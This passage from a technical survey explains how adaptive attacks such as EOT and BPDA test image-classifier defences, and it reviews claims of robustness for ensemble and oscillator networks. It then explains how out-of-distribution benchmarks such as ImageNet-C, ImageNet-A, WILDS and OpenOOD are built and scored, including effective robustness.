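The new attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than the developers' own. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to theirs. Others had chosen a loss that did not reliably indicate whether the attack had changed the model's prediction. For example, an attack might push an image's internal features as far as possible from their original values. Features can move a long way without changing the predicted label, so the model might still correctly classify the image with the highest loss.

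The two studies make a strong case for adaptive evaluation, since the defences had already withstood their developers' attacks. They also show that an attack described as adaptive can still be weak, because the result depends on the attacker's skill and effort, and developers have a reason to stop once their defence looks good. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. The AI agents in *AutoAdvExBench* have since designed some successful attacks on their own, though they broke only a minority of the defences in real research code. Adaptive testing has also lowered the reported robustness of many defences for language models.

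### Averaging over a defence's random choices

The random resizing and padding defense enlarges a 299-pixel-wide ImageNet picture to a random width of up to 330 pixels and places it at random within a 331-by-331 frame. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The developers attacked a small fixed set of these and called an attack on many more "computationally impossible". Their perturbations were tuned to the chosen combinations and often failed on others.

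The attack in *Obfuscated Gradients* sampled new patterns at every step, so it never needed to try them all. It reduced accuracy to zero even when an attack counted as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

This is EOT, which averages the gradient over k random draws at each step. The number of draws it needs depends on how noisy the gradient is. For one pixel value, let μ be the mean of the gradient over all possible draws and s its standard deviation. The average of k draws has the same mean, but its standard deviation is only $s/\sqrt{k}$. PGD under L-infinity uses just the sign of the gradient. If the average is roughly normally distributed, it has the correct sign with probability

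$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{k}\,|\mu|}{s}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose the noise is ten times as large as the mean. A single draw then gives the correct sign 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, compared with 67% for 20 draws and 84% for 100. Small advantages add up over many steps, so an attack can work with a modest k. Ten draws per step were enough to reduce one defence, which randomly switches off units in the network, to zero accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its developers had tested it with a single gradient step.

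### Gradients that are wrong in every draw

Averaging the gradient over k draws cancels only the errors that differ between draws. If the attacker's code computes the gradient wrongly, every draw may contain the same error, and a larger k then gives a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

Defences that clean the image before classifying it are prone to this problem. PixelDefend uses a generative model, a network trained to estimate how probable an image is, to replace the input with a more probable image nearby. Its developers thought an attack through the whole defence was impractical because the gradients vanish and the attack would need a lot of computation. *Obfuscated Gradients* lowered its accuracy from 46% to 9% by approximating the gradient with BPDA.

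Diffusion purification is a newer defence of this type. It uses a generative model to remove noise from the image in many small random steps, then passes the result to an ordinary classifier. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-Time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues use the term "test-time defence" for any method that alters the input or the model during classification.

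An attacker needs to average over the random choices in purification and also compute a usable gradient through the whole chain of steps. A shortcut that saves memory may introduce an error at every step, and the measured robust accuracy may then be too high however many draws the attacker averages. The attacker can check the gradient by holding the random choices fixed, changing the image very slightly and comparing the change in the loss with the change calculated from the gradient. This finds mistakes in the code, but it won't reveal cases where following a correct gradient still leaves the search stuck.

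### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, without adversarial training. It compared these with leading RobustBench entries, which scored 73.71% and 42.67%. With light adversarial training, its figures rose to 78% and 51%.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's network receives each image at four resolutions, from 32 × 32 pixels down to 4 × 4, with random noise, small shifts and slight changes of contrast and colour. Simple classifiers attached to the inner layers make their own predictions. The researchers had found that an attack on the final layer leaves most earlier layers' predictions nearly unchanged, so combining the predictions might recover the correct answer.

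Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined the layers with a rule called CrossMax rather than a plain average, which would let one very confident layer determine the result. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from all of that class's scores, and finally takes the third-highest value for each class. As an attacker raises the score for a wrong class, a different layer may supply that value. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this as an obstacle for attackers, but it also makes the gradient depend on only a few layers, which can change from one step to the next.

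The claim looked convincing for two reasons. First, Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured robust accuracy with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomized models, which they ran only at the end, without tuning their model against it. Second, attacks on their model produced recognisable features of the wrong class, whereas attacks on an ordinary network usually add what looks like noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial perturbations typically make sense to people will also be robust.

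The main CIFAR-10 figure came from 128 test images, so its 95% margin of error is nearly eight points. That is too wide to establish that the model ranked third on a leaderboard, or that the adversarially trained version beat the leader by about five points.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also ran an ablation, which removes or changes one component at a time. On an ensemble of ten networks at 4/255, robust accuracy was 22% with both of CrossMax's subtractions in the stated order and at most 4% with any other arrangement. They took a similar test on the full model as evidence that CrossMax was probably not masking gradients. But an ablation can't show this if the attack stays the same throughout, because a component that only makes that attack fail raises the score just as real robustness would.

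### An attack that exceeded its own budget

In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that an adaptive attack had reduced the defence's robust accuracy to almost zero. Fort tried to reproduce the result and found that the attack's perturbations were far too large. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) traces the error to one step in the code.

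The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds and limited the perturbation to 8 colour levels in each round. But after the first round, the code measured that limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image. A red value of 120 could therefore reach 128 in the first round and 136 in the second. When Fort ran the code, the largest change was 8 levels after one round, 15.8 after two and 30.5 after four, and it could in principle reach 160. The attackers, who acknowledged the mistake, included Carlini and Tramèr. Both had also worked on the 2020 study, so even experienced researchers can make this kind of error. Comparing each final image with its original would have revealed it.

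With the limit corrected, the attack still lowered robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, using 100 test images from each dataset. Zhang and colleagues attributed the original scores to gradient masking. The defence therefore lost most of its reported robustness, though less than with the faulty attack.

Fort objects that the attackers used a weaker demonstration version of the defence. On a stronger version, which combines all 54 layers of a large network, his own correctly limited attack left a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. This does not conflict much with the corrected result of 14%, which came from only 100 images and so has a 95% interval of about 9% to 22%. The two tests also used different models. His figure is an upper bound, and it does not support the original claim of 48%.

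The corrected result counts against the idea that meaningful perturbations imply robustness, since this network produces meaningful perturbations but has very little robustness. Fort suggests that some of the successful attacks also change what people see. He showed a lecture audience two altered pictures, a house that the model now labelled a road and a sea that it labelled a mountain. Most of the audience agreed with the model when choosing from a short list of classes. If such cases are common, a perturbation budget of 8/255 sometimes changes what a picture shows, and the benchmark wrongly counts the model's new label as a failure. Two pictures, shown to an audience that was given a list of answers, are not enough to tell how common these cases are.

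### Oscillatory Predictive Learning

In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues made a claim similar to the one for *Ensemble everything everywhere*. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, they report that their method, Oscillatory Predictive Learning, reaches 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 figure is an average over five trained models, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points.

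Its network replaces ordinary units with oscillators, each represented by an arrow of length 1. At every update, oscillator i changes direction according to

$$x_i\leftarrow\mathrm{norm}\Big(x_i+\gamma\big[\Omega_i x_i+\mathrm{Proj}_{x_i}\big(y_i+\textstyle\sum_j J_{ij}x_j\big)\big]\Big).$$

Here $\Omega_i$ makes the arrow rotate by itself, $y_i$ is the signal from the image, and the weights $J_{ij}$ connect the oscillator to nearby ones. Proj keeps only the part of these influences that turns the arrow, γ sets the step size, and norm restores the length to 1. In the standard version, the arrows have two dimensions and start in random directions. The network has three blocks, each performing three updates. Habibi and colleagues suggest that neighbouring oscillators pull a disturbed one back into alignment with them.

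The network first learns, without labels, to predict its representation of one altered copy of an image from another altered copy. It then trains on labelled images in the ordinary way. If the network's robustness is real, it takes very little compute to achieve. Training needs about 4 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, roughly 1/358 of the amount for an adversarially trained model with 73.71% robust accuracy.

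Habibi and colleagues tested which components the result depends on. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.17 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 with predictive pretraining | 82.04 | 0.17 |
| Oscillators without pretraining | 84.99 | 64.98 |
| Oscillators with pretraining | 86.81 | 76.63 |
| The same, five updates per block | 65.36 | 54.05 |
| The same, four-dimensional oscillators | 92.06 | 0.03 |
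| Deterministic variant | 85.25 | 76.81 |

The scores near zero rule out an attack that does nothing, and they show that pretraining is useless here without oscillators. As with CrossMax, though, the ablations can't distinguish a component that makes the network robust from one that only makes the attack fail. Habibi and colleagues conjecture that two-dimensional oscillators are too tightly coupled for an attacker to move them separately, while four dimensions leave more freedom. Two dimensions might instead make the gradients misleading, which would produce the same collapse in the table.

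The deterministic variant starts the oscillators in fixed directions, so its score suggests that noise from a random start does not explain the robust accuracy. The variant was run once, with slightly different training settings, and Habibi and colleagues appear to have tested it with the same attack as the others. Their text compares it with a matching random model. However, the variant was pretrained without one part of the loss, and the only random model in the comparison that also omits that part has four-dimensional oscillators. The effect of the random start alone is therefore unclear.

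Results also vary more than the standard deviation of 0.76 suggests. Two runs with identical listed settings had robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%. Another run, listed with the same settings as the main model, scored 74.20%, more than three standard deviations below the average. Either training is sometimes unstable or the table omits a setting that matters.

### What the diagnostics exclude

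Habibi and colleagues ran several more attacks on the standard model to check for gradient masking. All the results below are for L-infinity at 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81 |
| Square | 81.81 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 77.90 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 76.51 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10 |
| AutoAttack for random models | 76.63 |
| Examples transferred from a ResNet-50 | 70.59 |

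PGD used five random starts and averaged each gradient over five draws, while AutoAttack averaged over 20. Accuracy falls as PGD takes more steps, so the gradients are at least somewhat useful. The last doubling of the number of steps lowers accuracy by only 0.41 points, so it is unlikely that the attack just needed more steps. The gradients could still be useful near the original image but misleading further away.

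Square does worse than the gradient attacks, as expected. Habibi and colleagues treat this as evidence against gradient masking, but the evidence is weak when the model is random, because randomness alone can disrupt Square. Boytsov and colleagues found this with ensembles of ordinary networks that had no real robustness.

They also added random noise to the images, and the full model was the most accurate of the four networks they compared at every noise level. On CIFAR-10-C, whose images are corrupted with simulated defects such as fog and blur, its average accuracy was 82.61%, compared with 80.69% for oscillators without pretraining. These results show that the model doesn't break under just any small disturbance, but they are little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who searches for the most damaging one.

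The transfer result is the most worrying because the white-box attacks must have missed adversarial examples. Examples made on a conventional network, without access to the oscillators, lowered accuracy six points further than white-box AutoAttack did. Under L2, accuracy was also lower under transfer (78.52%) than under white-box PGD (82.11%). Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger adaptive attack may lower the score.

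Comparing the two oscillator models makes partial gradient masking more plausible. Pretraining raised accuracy under AutoAttack by nearly 12 points, from 64.98% to 76.63%, but raised accuracy on transferred examples by less than 4, from 67.05% to 70.59%. AutoAttack was the stronger attack, as expected, only on the model without pretraining. Pretraining may add a little robustness and also make the gradients harder to use. Accuracy on transferred examples is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so it can't show how robust either model really is.

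A conventional ResNet-50 is also a poor substitute for a network of oscillators. Adversarial examples made on a closer substitute, such as the deterministic variant, might transfer better. The binarization test could show whether the white-box attack finds a planted adversarial example through the oscillators.

### Why the score has no place on the leaderboard

The 76.63% figure is higher than the 75.28% of the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, but the two come from different tests. RobustBench excludes randomized models and runs all four AutoAttack components, including targeted attacks and Square. AutoAttack's version for randomized models runs only two forms of Auto-PGD, both untargeted, so the higher score may reflect a weaker attack.

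Habibi and colleagues treat leaderboard scores only as context. They compare their result with other random defences, including 71.29% for diffusion purification, and claim a lead of 5.34 points. That comparison also depends on how well each attack worked. The transferred examples alone limit the new model to 70.59%, below both the purification figure and the best RobustBench entry. Running standard AutoAttack on the deterministic variant would give a more comparable number, provided the variant's fixed updates meet the leaderboard's entry rules.

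## How out-of-distribution test sets are built

Out-of-distribution testing involves no attack, so the value of a score as evidence depends mainly on the test data. Ideally, the test data differ from the training data in only one way, and that difference is known. Each method of building a test set only partly achieves this.

| Method | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupting existing photographs | Noise, blur or simulated weather, by a set amount | The photographs and their labels |
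| Collecting new photographs | The images, often with a new style, setting or difficulty | The list of classes |
| Holding out whole domains | The hospital, camera or region | The task and the data format |
| Generating images | Style or weather, by a graded amount | The class and rough layout, if the generator works |

### Corrupting existing photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C. It applies 15 types of corruption to the 50,000 images on which researchers usually test ImageNet classifiers:

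- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types has five severities, which makes 75 versions of every photograph and 3.75 million test images in total. The underlying photographs stay the same, so any fall in accuracy must come from the corruption.

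Write $E_{s,c}$ for a model's error rate under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error compares it with the error rate of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) averages a model's errors over the 15 corruption types, after dividing the error on each type by AlexNet's. The division adjusts for difficulty, since fog tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does. AlexNet scores 100%, and lower is better.

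Suppose a model misclassifies 30%, 36%, 44%, 52% and 63% of images at five increasing levels of fog, while AlexNet misclassifies 60%, 68%, 75%, 82% and 90%. The model's error rates add up to 225% and AlexNet's to 375%, so the model's corruption error for fog is 225/375, or 60%.

Some of that advantage may come from better accuracy on clear images, so the relative corruption error subtracts each model's clean error at every severity. If the clean error rates are 24% and 44%, the sums fall to 105 and 155, and the relative error is 68%. In the 2019 results, a ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105%. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but the corruptions increased its error rate slightly more.

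Not all papers use this metric. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), for example, reports plain mean accuracy over 19 corruptions, so its figures can't be compared with an mCE. Four of those 19 are extra types that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for choosing a model's settings. They ask developers not to train on the main 15, because a model that has learned to handle one kind of blur may do no better on a new kind.

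### Repeating ImageNet's own collection process

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to build a new test set with no distribution shift by following the process that produced ImageNet's original test images. They searched Flickr for pictures from a similar period and paid online workers to select those that showed the right object. The models they tested were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the resulting 10,000 images, known as ImageNetV2, than on the original set.

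The selection step seems to explain much of the drop in accuracy. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of candidate images, all with hand-checked labels. At least ten workers judged each image, and its selection frequency is the share of them who chose it.

| Selection rule | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
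| Accept any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst post-AlexNet convolutional networks tested. ImageNetV2 usually means the set built with the first rule, which may itself be harder than intended. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how often workers would choose an image, so some difficult images are included because they happened to get more votes than they usually would. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that correcting for statistical bias would reduce the accuracy drop to 3.6 points.

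### Changing the setting or the style

Photographs of chairs usually show them upright, on a floor and from the front, and a classifier may rely on those regularities. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* without these regularities by having workers photograph objects in their own homes, with randomly chosen backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The set has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. ImageNet classifiers of the time did 40–45% worse on the shared classes than on ImageNet.

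Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the three controls. But ObjectNet's images also come from a different source than ImageNet's, so differences in the particular objects and cameras may account for some of it. ObjectNet's images are easier in one respect, since most objects are centred and unobstructed.

ObjectNet has no training set, and its terms of use forbid using its images to tune any model. Each image has a red border one pixel wide, which makes it easier to spot if it ends up in someone's training data. Evaluators remove the border before testing.

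ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness*, changes the style of the images. It contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, toys, tattoos and origami, whereas the original ImageNet was meant to contain only photographs. A ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of the renditions but only 7.9% of ordinary photographs from the same 200 classes, a gap of 56 points. The gap would have looked about 16 points smaller if the baseline had been the model's error rate on all 1,000 classes, which is about 24% because many of those classes are hard to tell apart.

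### Keeping only the images that a model gets wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from unaltered photographs that two ResNet-50 networks had misclassified. They ran both networks on ten crops of each candidate image and discarded the image if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a confidence above 15%. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear and picked clear images by hand.

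"Natural Adversarial Examples" started with 81,413 dragonfly photographs for its test set, ImageNet-A. Filtering with neural networks left 8,925, limiting repeats of the same confusion left 1,452, and the final set includes 80 dragonfly photographs. The complete test set has 7,500 images in 200 classes, and the paper estimates that people classify about 90% of them correctly.

This kind of filter is biased against models that resemble the one used for filtering. If f is the filtering model and g is the model under test, g's accuracy on the filtered images is

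$$1-P(g\text{ is wrong}\mid f\text{ is wrong}),$$

which depends on how many mistakes the two models share as well as on how good g is. Suppose f and two other models each get 9,000 of 10,000 candidate images right. The 1,000 images that f gets wrong become the test set. A model with a similar design shares 600 of those errors and scores 40%, while a very different model shares 300 and scores 70%. Neither is better on the original pool.

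The results for ImageNet-A, which was filtered using ResNet-50, fit this pattern. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% right, while DeiT-base, a vision transformer without convolutions, got 28.2%. The filter may explain only part of this gap, because DeiT-base also had a different training recipe. *Natural Adversarial Examples* emphasises that the images still fooled every architecture it tested, which suggests that the models share real weaknesses. Comparing a ResNet with a transformer on ImageNet-A is therefore hard to interpret. Comparisons are fairer between models that are about equally unlike ResNet-50. Filtering with several unrelated architectures would spread the bias more evenly.

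In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, reached about 77% accuracy on ImageNet-A, though its training data may have included pictures similar to those in the test set.

### Leaving whole hospitals and cameras out of training

If a dataset records where each example came from, researchers can create a distribution shift by holding out whole sources from training, without collecting new data. WILDS, a suite by Koh and colleagues, includes microscope images of tissue from five hospitals. Developers train a tumour detector on images from three hospitals, choose its settings using the fourth, and test it on the fifth. Another WILDS dataset tests animal recognition on photographs from 48 camera traps excluded from the training data.

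The number of held-out domains matters as well as the number of images. The fifth hospital is only one example of a new hospital, however many images it supplies, and a model might score very differently on another. The result for 48 cameras is better evidence of how a model will perform on a new camera.

Images from a new domain may also be inherently harder. To check this, Koh and colleagues recommend training a comparison model on data from the test domain, if there is enough of it. If that model also does badly, the shift isn't the cause of the low score.

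*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark of seven datasets that holds out each domain in turn for testing. One dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, so the evaluator trains a model on three styles and tests it on the fourth. DomainBed requires developers to state how they choose a model's settings, because choosing them by accuracy on the held-out domain leaks information about it. With equally careful tuning, ordinary training did about as well as methods designed to generalize to new domains.

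Hospitals differ in their equipment, staining and patients, so a lower score at a new hospital could come from any of these differences. *The Many Faces of Robustness* separates some causes with a set of shopfront photographs from Google StreetView. The training images were taken in North America in 2019 with a new camera system, and each test set changes only one of the country, year and camera. Error rates roughly doubled on French shops but changed much less when the year or camera differed. French architecture and shop design look noticeably different, whereas Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues found no consistent visible signs of the year or camera.

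### Detecting inputs from unknown classes

All these tests use objects from known classes, which the model should still classify correctly. Out-of-distribution detection is a separate task in which the input belongs to no known class, so any label would be wrong and the model should flag the input instead. For example, a cartoon lighthouse tests classification under shift if "lighthouse" is a known class, and detection otherwise.

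A detector gives each input an anomaly score. The simplest takes the classifier's highest class probability and reverses its sign, so low confidence means a high anomaly score. The usual measure of quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random unknown input has a higher anomaly score than a random known one, with ties counting half:

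$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(a_{\text{unknown}}>a_{\text{known}})+\tfrac12P(a_{\text{unknown}}=a_{\text{known}}).$$

Suppose three known images score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two unknown images score 0.5 and 0.9. The unknown image scores higher in five of the six pairs of one known and one unknown image, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Guessing gives 50% whatever the mix of known and unknown images. Some papers instead report the area under the precision-recall curve, where the score from guessing depends on the mix. *Natural Adversarial Examples* uses this measure for ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 unknown images. Guessing would score 16.67%, and a ResNet-50 scored 16.2%. The images were selected because a ResNet-50 was confident about them, so the filter is biased here too.

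Detection is easier if the unknown images look nothing like the known ones. OpenOOD, a public benchmark suite first released in 2022, therefore reports results for two tiers. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near tier uses small photographs of other objects, from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The far tier includes handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. A detector can do well on the far tier using only crude differences in colour or texture, so a high score there is little evidence that it would detect an unfamiliar animal.

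OpenOOD version 1.5 (2023) also tests both tasks together. It adds shifted images of known classes, including some from ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, and counts rejecting them as an error. Otherwise, a detector could score well by rejecting any image with an unusual style.

The unknown images must also contain no objects from the classes the classifier was trained on. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation*, inspected the test sets used with ImageNet classifiers and found ImageNet objects in many of the images. In some sets, more than half the images contained one. They built a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked each image by hand for ImageNet objects. OpenOOD 1.5 uses NINCO in its near tier for ImageNet.

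Contamination puts a ceiling on the score of a good detector. Suppose a share q of the "unknown" images actually show known classes. A perfect detector ranks every real unknown above every known image but can't separate the mislabelled images from other known ones, so it wins only half of those pairs. Its AUROC is

$$(1-q)\times 1+q\times\tfrac12=1-\tfrac{q}{2}.$$

If half the images are contaminated, a perfect detector scores 75%, and a worse detector that only identifies which dataset an image came from could score higher.

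### Generating shifts of graded strength

Snow in a real photograph can be light or heavy, but most natural test sets only record whether it is there. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used the image generator Stable Diffusion to vary such shifts gradually. For each combination of class and shift, they trained an adapter, a small set of changes to the generator's parameters. If θ is the original list of parameters and Δ the adapter, the generator runs with

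$$\theta^*=\theta+s\,\Delta,$$

where s sets the strength of the shift. They switch the adapter on only after the first quarter of the generation process, when the rough layout is already in place. Raising s then adds snow to much the same scene.

The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts, of which eight are artistic styles and six are weather or airborne dust. Its 192,168 images include unshifted images and images at five severities. A strong adapter can destroy the object, so an automatic filter removes images that no longer seem to show the right class. On images labelled by hand, the filter caught 88% of these failures and wrongly removed 12% of valid images. An earlier type of filter caught 90% but wrongly removed 36%, and discarding hard images made the test too easy. In a user study of the final set, about 1% of the images showed the wrong class.

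Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that rankings can change with the strength of the shift, s. In the painting style, a standard vision transformer (ViT) did better than the other architectures at low strength and worse at high strength. They also recorded each image's failure point, the lowest s at which the classifier gets it wrong. Failures build up gradually as snow increases, but many appear suddenly at s = 1.5 in the cartoon style, possibly because classifiers start to label the images "comic book", which is an ImageNet class.

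The overall scores use relative corruption error, with AlexNet at 1 and lower values better.

| Network | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|
| VMamba | 0.574 |
| DeiT3 | 0.610 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.686 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.790 |
| ViT | 0.926 |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude that state-space models such as VMamba are more robust than transformers and convolutional networks, but the evidence is thin. DeiT3 and ViT are both transformers of similar size, yet the gap between them is almost nine times VMamba's lead over DeiT3. Differences in training could easily account for that lead.

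The filter may also favour some models. Two of its four checks compare image features before and after the shift, and one of these uses the network DINOv2. In a comparison of training methods, DINOv2's predecessor, DINOv1, performed best. If the two networks do well on similar images, the filter may have removed some of the images that DINOv1 would have got wrong.

Generated images are not fully realistic. In a test on 100 classes, a ResNet-50 classified only 74% of them correctly, even without a shift. Accuracy was lower on real photographs of bad weather than on generated ones. Dünkel and colleagues attribute this to other defects in the real photographs, such as poor image quality, but the generated weather may also be too mild.

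### Scoring quality and stability on driving data

The same methods work outside image classification. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, test models that predict where road users will move next, which a self-driving car needs to know. They take about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, measure one property of each and hold out the scenes at one extreme of it. The suite has three such tests:

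- *BackgroundAgents* holds out the 15% of scenes with the most road users who don't affect the car, then deletes those road users. Predictions for the car should stay the same.
- *EgoSafeShift* holds out the 15% of scenes with the highest danger scores for the car.
- *Environments* groups scenes by road layout and holds out the most distinctive groups, mainly long, straight roads.

Navarro and colleagues score models on quality and stability because a weak model may lose little accuracy under shift simply by having little to lose. Both scores use error measures m, such as the distance between the predicted and actual final positions. For each measure, they divide a reference error by the model's error, both on scenes like those in training ("seen") and on held-out scenes ("unseen"), and combine the two ratios:

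$$r=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\sqrt{\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{seen}}}{m_{\text{seen}}}\cdot\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{unseen}}}{m_{\text{unseen}}}}.$$

Here $\mathcal M$ is the set of five error measures. The reference for quality is a simple model whose only input is the car's own past movement. The reference for stability is the same model trained and tested on a random split.

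On *Environments*, for example, a model called Wayformer has a final-position error of 2.717 metres on seen scenes and 2.934 on unseen ones. The simple model's errors are 8.042 and 7.676, which are 2.96 and 2.62 times Wayformer's, giving Wayformer a quality of 2.78 on this measure. With a random split, Wayformer's errors were 2.306 and 2.327, so its stability is only 0.82. The table averages the published scores over the three tests.

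| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Simple reference model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The rankings by stability and by accuracy are nearly opposite. The simple model is the most stable but by far the least accurate, so stability alone would be a poor basis for choosing a model. Small differences in stability also mean little, because Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per test.

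A quality score that averages several error measures can hide a serious weakness. On the held-out *EgoSafeShift* scenes, Wayformer had the highest score because its predicted positions were much more accurate, but its predicted paths came too close to another road user in 6.6% of cases, compared with 5.3% for the simple model and 3.2% for AutoBot. Anyone using the suite to judge safety should read the collision rates separately.

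## Separating an out-of-distribution advantage from higher ordinary accuracy

To show that a method makes models more robust to a shift, and not just better at the task in general, an evaluator has to predict the new model's accuracy on shifted data from its ordinary accuracy and show that its actual accuracy is higher.

### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues found that models ranked in nearly the same order on ImageNet's original test set and on ImageNetV2. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Taori and colleagues found similar trends on other natural shifts. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the finding to satellite images and camera-trap photographs. The same trend held across different architectures, training-set sizes and training times.

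The trend bends when plotted in percentages, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Taori and colleagues therefore fit it on the logit scale, where logit(a) = ln(a/(1 − a)) is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. With slope k and intercept c, the predicted accuracy under shift is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_{\text{shift}}=\mathrm{logit}^{-1}\big(k\cdot\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ord}})+c\big).$$

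They estimate k and c from models with ordinary training. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model exceeds the prediction:

$$\mathrm{ER}(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_{\text{shift}}(f).$$

With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.7, the shift roughly halves the odds of a correct answer, since e^−0.7 is about 0.5. A model at 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to about 2 to 1, or 66.5% accuracy.

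| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 66.5% | +3.5 points |
| B | 90% | 80% | 81.7% | −1.7 points |

Both models lose ten points of accuracy, so the size of the drop doesn't distinguish them. B is the better choice for the shifted data, but A is the one whose training may have added robustness.

Effective robustness can also rise when a change makes a model worse. Suppose a model starts on the line, with 80% ordinary accuracy and 66.5% shifted accuracy, and a new training method lowers these to 70% and 60%. The predicted shifted accuracy at 70% ordinary accuracy is 53.7%, so effective robustness rises from zero to 6.3 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the method causes, which here is −6.5 points. A useful method should have positive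 values for both.

Most of the robustness methods tested gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases, but most of the accuracy gap remained.

The measure depends on the fitted line as well as the model. With 1,000 shifted images, the 95% margin of error on A's score is about 2.8 points, before allowing for uncertainty in the fit. Using one line also assumes that "ordinary" accuracy means the same thing for every model. ImageNet's test set comes from the same source as the training data of a model trained on ImageNet, but it is a shifted test for a model trained on web images. The web-trained model can therefore sit above the line because its ordinary score is unusually low for its ability.

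### When the line fails

Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations between ordinary and out-of-distribution accuracy on some of the synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10 and on the WILDS tumour images. When the correlation is weak, ordinary accuracy doesn't reliably predict a model's accuracy on shifted data, such as images from a new hospital. Effective robustness then means little, because it is measured relative to that prediction.

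The correlation between ordinary and out-of-distribution accuracy can even turn negative. In *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that wrong labels in the training data can be enough to reverse it when combined with nuisance features, which are details of the input unrelated to the class. To fit a wrongly labelled photograph, a network has to use some such detail, since the object points to a different label. This may barely reduce accuracy on images from the same source, but it can cause errors when a shift changes those details. They showed the effect on synthetic and real data.

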